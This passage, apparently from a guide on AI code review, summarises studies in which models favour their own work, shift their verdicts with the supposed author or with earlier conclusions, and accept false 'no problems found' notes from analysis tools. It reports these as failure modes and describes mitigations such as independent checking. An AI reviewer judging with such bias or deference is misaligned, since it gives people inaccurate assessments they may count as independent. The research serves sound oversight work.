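The preference may be weaker when a model can check the work against clear requirements. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found little or no self-preference when four models revised text whose compliance with instructions could be verified. In code review, a model can run `delivery_fee(50)` and compare the result with the ticket, but whether a design is easy to maintain is more a matter of judgement, which leaves more room for favouritism.

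#### Context and earlier verdicts

A review by a different model isn't independent if that model is also shown what others have concluded. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) kept the code the same and varied only the information around it. The verdicts of all eight models shifted with the supposed author, the wording of the task or the result of an earlier analysis. On the whole, this changed how readily the models reported a vulnerability but didn't make them better at telling vulnerable code from safe code.

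In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models notes that supposedly came from a code analysis program. When a note falsely warned that a safety check was missing, the models often looked for the check and found it. They were less likely to question a note that falsely reported that a check was present. An AI reviewer that receives a "no problems found" message from an earlier tool may therefore miss the same error, and a person who sees both results may count them as independent opinions.

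Instructions in the prompt did not reliably make the models more sceptical. Having the model check each note against the code in a separate request, then showing it which notes had failed, worked better. For one model, this raised accuracy by 12 percentage points when the notes contained false assurances and did not lower it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant. A project can also avoid part of the problem by giving the AI reviewer the ticket and the code but withholding earlier verdicts until it has reached its own, the same order a person follows when judging first.
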